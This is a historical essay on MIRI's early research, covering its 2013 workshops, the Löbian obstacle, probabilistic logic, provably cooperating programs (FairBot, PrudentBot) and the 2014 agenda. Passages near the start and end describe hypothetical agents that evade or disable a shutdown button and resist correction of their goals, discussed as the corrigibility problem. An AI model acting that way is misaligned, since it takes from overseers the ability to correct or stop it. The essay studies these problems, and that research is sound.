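Yudkowsky had allowed that the obstacle might turn out not to matter. In the October 2013 conversation, he and Muehlhauser spoke with Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers: Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science.

Steinhardt did not agree that reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, was widely acknowledged as an important problem in AI. He also doubted that designers had to build in safety from the start. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it. Amodei gave the example of a vision system, which nobody designs with safety in mind and whose way of classifying what it sees nobody understands exactly. He was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous because it contained one, and asked at what level of the design the overall goals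 began to matter.

Yudkowsky answered that he would be happy to put a well-understood vision system into a Friendly AI. Parts that only form beliefs can be less rigorous, because "reality bites back". An AI that believed things fall upwards, for example, would soon stop working. Nothing similar happens if a tenth of its utility function changes, since the other nine tenths give it no way to detect the error. He therefore wanted rigour mainly where the system rewrites itself or chooses its policies. Somebody might reuse pieces of an existing AI in a Friendly one, but probably could not add a Friendly design to a finished AI. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers build differently from ordinary software because they need guarantees about what it will do.

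They then argued about what could provide such guarantees. Steinhardt favoured statistical methods and thought logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, according to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript. Yudkowsky trusted statistical tests only under the conditions in which they were run. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. With a 0.1% chance of ruin at each rewrite, an AI would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them.

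His example was an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times by making them smile, and then becomes powerful enough to cover the world with smiling faces. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world was too brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was trying to do.

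That answers the objection about the AI's intelligence, but it does not show that proofs would do better. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could prove theorems about the outside world in this way. He hoped only to prove that the AI's reasoning would not deteriorate as it rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky conceded more about the Löbian obstacle, saying that it was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that the eventual theory might avoid it altogether. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, and he had found very few problems like that. MIRI gave the obstacle attention in 2013 partly because he knew how to state it, so that attention is weak evidence that he thought it especially important.

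### How much of the work is stating the problem

Amodei thought Yudkowsky was making this too hard for himself, and that capable people would formalise a problem on their own if MIRI explained in plain English what it was and why it mattered. Yudkowsky did not expect that to work. Steinhardt agreed that precise statements would attract more people, but said this was only because Yudkowsky would already have done 70–80% of the research. For the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky put the figure nearer 50%.

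They tested this, more or less by accident, when Yudkowsky offered Steinhardt a new problem: describe an agent that rewrites itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this had nothing to do with agents, and that an agent with goals would build itself a new machine without the button. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can, subject to keeping the button in working order. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent could keep the button working and still put a hand in front of it. Steinhardt now understood what Yudkowsky wanted, but thought that researchers would have to solve several other problems first.

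Each side could claim some support from this. A one-sentence description had misled a good computer scientist twice, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But a short conversation corrected the misunderstanding, and Yudkowsky didn't need to solve half the problem beforehand.

Researchers also need a reason to care about a problem, however precisely it is stated. When Yudkowsky talked about self-modification at MIT that month, the conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's utility function to stay the same. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of a January 2014 conversation, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that "cultural distance and communication distance" might be MIRI's bigger problem with other researchers. Steinhardt would have started with the harm that badly engineered autonomous systems can do. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited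 by the approach.

Muehlhauser's experience gave some support to Yudkowsky's view. In MIRI's review of 2013, he wrote that perhaps the most common complaint he heard from the researchers MIRI most wanted was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to understand without more effort than they were willing to make.

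## Which problems the workshops took up

MIRI reconsidered its plans between January and March 2013, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over MIRI's rationality training. MIRI decided to do less outreach and concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) called a Friendly AI problem a "math problem" if someone could already state it precisely, and a "philosophy problem" otherwise. By this standard, the Löbian obstacle was a math problem and value extrapolation was a philosophy problem.

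MIRI thought good philosophical work was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician could grasp a precise problem quickly and work on it without sharing MIRI's opinions about AI. As evidence, it mentioned that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing online. This is weak evidence, since commenting takes far less effort than collaborating. In the October 2013 conversation that MIRI transcribed, Muehlhauser added that technical work attracted very able people more easily, and that he wanted such people to think about strategy too. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

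The decision ruled out much of the 2012 list before any of that year's workshops met. Shulman would keep working on strategy, but MIRI planned no workshops on strategy or the philosophical questions about goals. It expected most workshops to cost only about $5,000, and wanted to try several formats and groups before hiring anyone.

### November 2012: a system that describes its own beliefs

The workshop series was modelled on an experiment in November 2012. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked from 11 to 18 November with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google on systems that reason about themselves. Christiano arrived with the main idea, as Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, and the four developed it into a draft paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

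The paper concerns Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a word "true" that applies correctly to all its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". Some logicians respond by letting such sentences be neither true nor false. According to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, this also leaves many harmless statements about the system itself undefined. Christiano and his co-authors instead assigned probabilities to sentences.

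A system that gives every sentence a probability still cannot always know exactly what those probabilities are. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.5". If the system gave G a probability of 0.5 or more, it would know that G was false and would have to give it 0 instead. If it gave G a probability below 0.5, it would know that G was true and would have to give it 1.

The paper avoids the contradiction by allowing a tiny error. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, however close together, the system gives a probability of 1 to the claim that it lies between them. The system can therefore give G a probability of 0.5, and a probability of 1 to the claim that this figure is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 0.5. The contradiction does not arise because the system leaves it uncertain whether the figure is just below 0.5.

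The proof that such a system exists starts with every consistent way of assigning probabilities to sentences. It pairs each assignment with the set of all assignments that describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem from topology then guarantees that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. The proof does not provide a way to compute such an assignment.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes a further limit. The system obeys the rule about its own probabilities but cannot be certain that it always does, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. This matters for the Löbian obstacle, which MIRI hoped to get around in a similar way, because an agent that approves a successor needs some general assurance about how the successor reasons. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein,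 2014), the research agenda that replaced the lists, reported that many of the obstacles from ordinary logic reappear in early versions of probabilistic logic.

### April 2013: programs that prove they will cooperate

The next workshop had twelve participants and lasted three weeks, though only five people stayed throughout. MIRI wanted to try as many problems as it could, to find out quickly which ones it could make progress on and who was good at them. Participants made the most progress on Christiano's probabilistic logic, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, and a framework LaVictoire had been developing for cooperation between programs.

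The framework applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would have had by cooperating. The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code.

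Economists had known since the 1980s that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. Two programs also cannot predict each other's choices by running each other, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

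In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though it seems just as consistent for both to defect. Vladimir Slepnev, a regular contributor to MIRI's decision theory mailing list, had proved in an unpublished draft that they cooperate.

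1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when there is a proof that the first will. Likewise, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would include a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem makes these proofs possible, although it is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its successor. The two programs can be written in different languages and, within certain limits, use different proof systems.

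FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 3 points. The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. It therefore defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and itself. It has to look for this second proof in a slightly stronger theory, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and arithmetic alone cannot establish that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent theory would prove everything.

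The authors found no satisfactory definition of the best program of this kind. They ignored how long the search takes in their proofs, but noted that a FairBot with a long enough time limit would behave the same way. The 2016 paper worked out the theory for programs with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

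### July to December 2013

The four remaining workshops each lasted a week. Eight people met in Berkeley in July to discuss the Löbian obstacle and logical uncertainty. Muehlhauser judged that they made less progress per day than the April group. Their main result was negative and, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, concerned reasoners that learn general mathematical truths as scientists do, becoming more confident in them the longer no counterexample appears.

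The difficulty is easiest to see with a program that runs searches one after another. It ends the first search when the reasoner is 90% sure that the search will never end, the second when the reasoner is 99% sure, the third at 99.9%, and so on. The statement "every search ends" is true, because if a search went on forever, the reasoner would grow ever surer of that and eventually reach the threshold that ends it. Yet the reasoner repeatedly becomes nearly certain that some search will never end, so if its probability for the true statement settles anywhere, it settles at 0.

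In September, eleven people worked on decision theory, among them Dai, Drescher and Slepnev. They extended the work on cooperation, made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, and invented new puzzles, including an "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem".

The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop at Oxford University. Its eleven participants returned to self-reference and logical uncertainty. One was Bas Steunebrink, who had worked with Schmidhuber on programs that rewrite themselves. Thirteen people continued with the same subjects in Berkeley in December and wrote up their results during the workshop or within days. Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts.

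MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the results. Fallenstein wrote three of the reports, including one on the 5-and-10 problem and another on an infinite sequence of theories. Unlike the theories in the infinite waterfall, these prove only true statements, though each proves merely that the next is consistent.

*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) described a problem that Christiano had brought to the workshop. Suppose a reasoner learns that some property holds for exactly 90% of the whole numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. It should presumably assign a 90% probability to the property holding for an arbitrary number in that range. Demski had proposed a method that builds up a set of beliefs by drawing sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely to come early, and keeping those that are consistent with the rest. Hahn's group argued that this method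 gives a probability of about 50% for a number with a short description, because it tends to decide such cases early, with roughly even odds, and makes up the 90% from numbers that are harder to describe.

In the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, one reader calculated that the answer would be 90% after all if the reasoner accounted for the evidence correctly. The write-up's author conceded that something might be "fishy", since he had been in a rush, but offered another version of the example that he thought had the same problem. Another reader doubted that the awkward cases carried much weight. Publishing quickly brought useful criticism but did not help with the complaint that MIRI's work was too informal.

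### What the workshops left out

MIRI used the April workshop to test which problems were tractable and mostly continued with those at later workshops, rather than working down either list. The choice of problems also depended heavily on what people brought with them, such as Christiano's ideas in November 2012 and December 2013, LaVictoire's framework, and a draft of the tiling paper that Yudkowsky rewrote after April. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on problems MIRI had already chosen, so newcomers mostly learned about those. In December, the mathematician Nik Weaver used one of these sessions to present his response to the tiling paper.

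| Problem | List | Work in 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective decision theory and the Löbian obstacle | 2012 | Taken up at every workshop except September's |
| Logical uncertainty | 2011 and 2012 | Taken up in July, November and December 2013 |
| Gaps in timeless decision theory, including the 5-and-10 problem | 2011 and 2012 | Taken up in April and September 2013, with one report in December |
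| Naturalized induction | Draft of the 2012 list | Written up from December 2013, but not a workshop theme |
| Anthropic reasoning and hypercomputation | 2011 and 2012 | Left aside |
| Ontological shifts | 2012 | Left aside |
| Utility functions from human behaviour | 2011 and 2012 | Left aside |
| Value extrapolation | 2012 | Left aside, apart from a short philosophical paper |
| Confinement and oracles | 2012 | Left aside |
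| Infinite ethics | 2012 | Left aside |
| Strategy | 2012 | Not a workshop theme, though MIRI's staff worked on it |

The workshops took up logical uncertainty and, in part, the mixture of causal and mathematical inference, two of the five problems that readers quoted from Yudkowsky's 2011 talk. They addressed almost nothing about human values. MIRI's preference for mathematics explains most of this, but not all, because de Blanc had already treated ontological shifts mathematically and no workshop followed up on that work.

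### Muehlhauser's assessment

Muehlhauser judged the year by three goals: finding people to hire, introducing others to the research, and making progress. He thought MIRI had met the goals for hiring and progress. By his estimate, it published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years together, though the earlier total was small.

According to MIRI's review of the year, 35 researchers filled the 55 places at its five workshops in 2013. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held faculty posts. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. MIRI had received 227 serious applications since June. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had barely known before.

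He expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, and MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) announced two new Friendly AI researchers that March, Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had attended four workshops, according to MIRI. Soares had worked through several textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses before coming to the December workshop.

The second goal went less well. Many researchers had learned about the problems, but Muehlhauser had hoped that more of them would go on to do independent work. He wanted more experienced participants, who would know related results and how to prepare a paper for peer review. He also blamed MIRI's way of communicating, citing complaints about its informality. These are the director's own explanations, and he had no comparison group, but they fit the December reports, three of which came from one person who was about to join the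 staff.

### What the 2014 agenda kept and added

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda that replaced the lists. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that people could not safely leave to a future AI. They excluded program verification, for example, because many others were already studying it, although they thought it crucial.

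Four of the agenda's six topics concern agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have. Three of these were the main workshop themes: decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about smarter successors, which includes the Löbian obstacle. The fourth, "realistic world-models", combines naturalized induction with ontological shifts. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated ontological shifts with an agent that has to maximise the amount of diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, but comes to model the world using quantum physics. They acknowledged that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded more like general AI theory than safety research.

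Work on logical uncertainty has since advanced furthest. In 2016, MIRI researchers published a method called logical induction, which sets probabilities like market prices so that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. But logical uncertainty was still a difficulty for Demski's work on tiling in 2025. Naturalized induction seems to have had no comparable result by 2026, and researchers now usually treat it as part of the wider subject of embedded agency.

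The agenda took up human values again under the topic "value specification". Muehlhauser had considered copying brains, but Soares and Fallenstein proposed that a machine could learn values from labelled examples, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. If all the good examples showed happy people, however, the machine might conclude that lifelike puppets with happy faces were just as good. They therefore wanted it to notice what its examples left unclear and ask. They kept value extrapolation and uncertainty about morality, but described both as still largely philosophical. The agenda does not include strategy, infinite ethics, anthropic reasoning or hypercomputation among its problems, and it mentions confinement only briefly.

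The agenda's main addition was tolerance of programmers' mistakes. An agent with the wrong goals has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting them, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for agents that would accept correction, a property they called corrigibility. Neither list had posed this as a separate problem, but MIRI had already been discussing it, for example in Yudkowsky's shutdown-button puzzle from October 2013, which reappears in the agenda.

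An agent that loses points when somebody presses its shutdown button will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that gains points will press the button itself. Armstrong's proposal, "utility indifference", adjusts the points so that the agent expects the same total either way. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. One difficulty is that an agent with nothing to gain or lose from the button also has no reason to keep it working.
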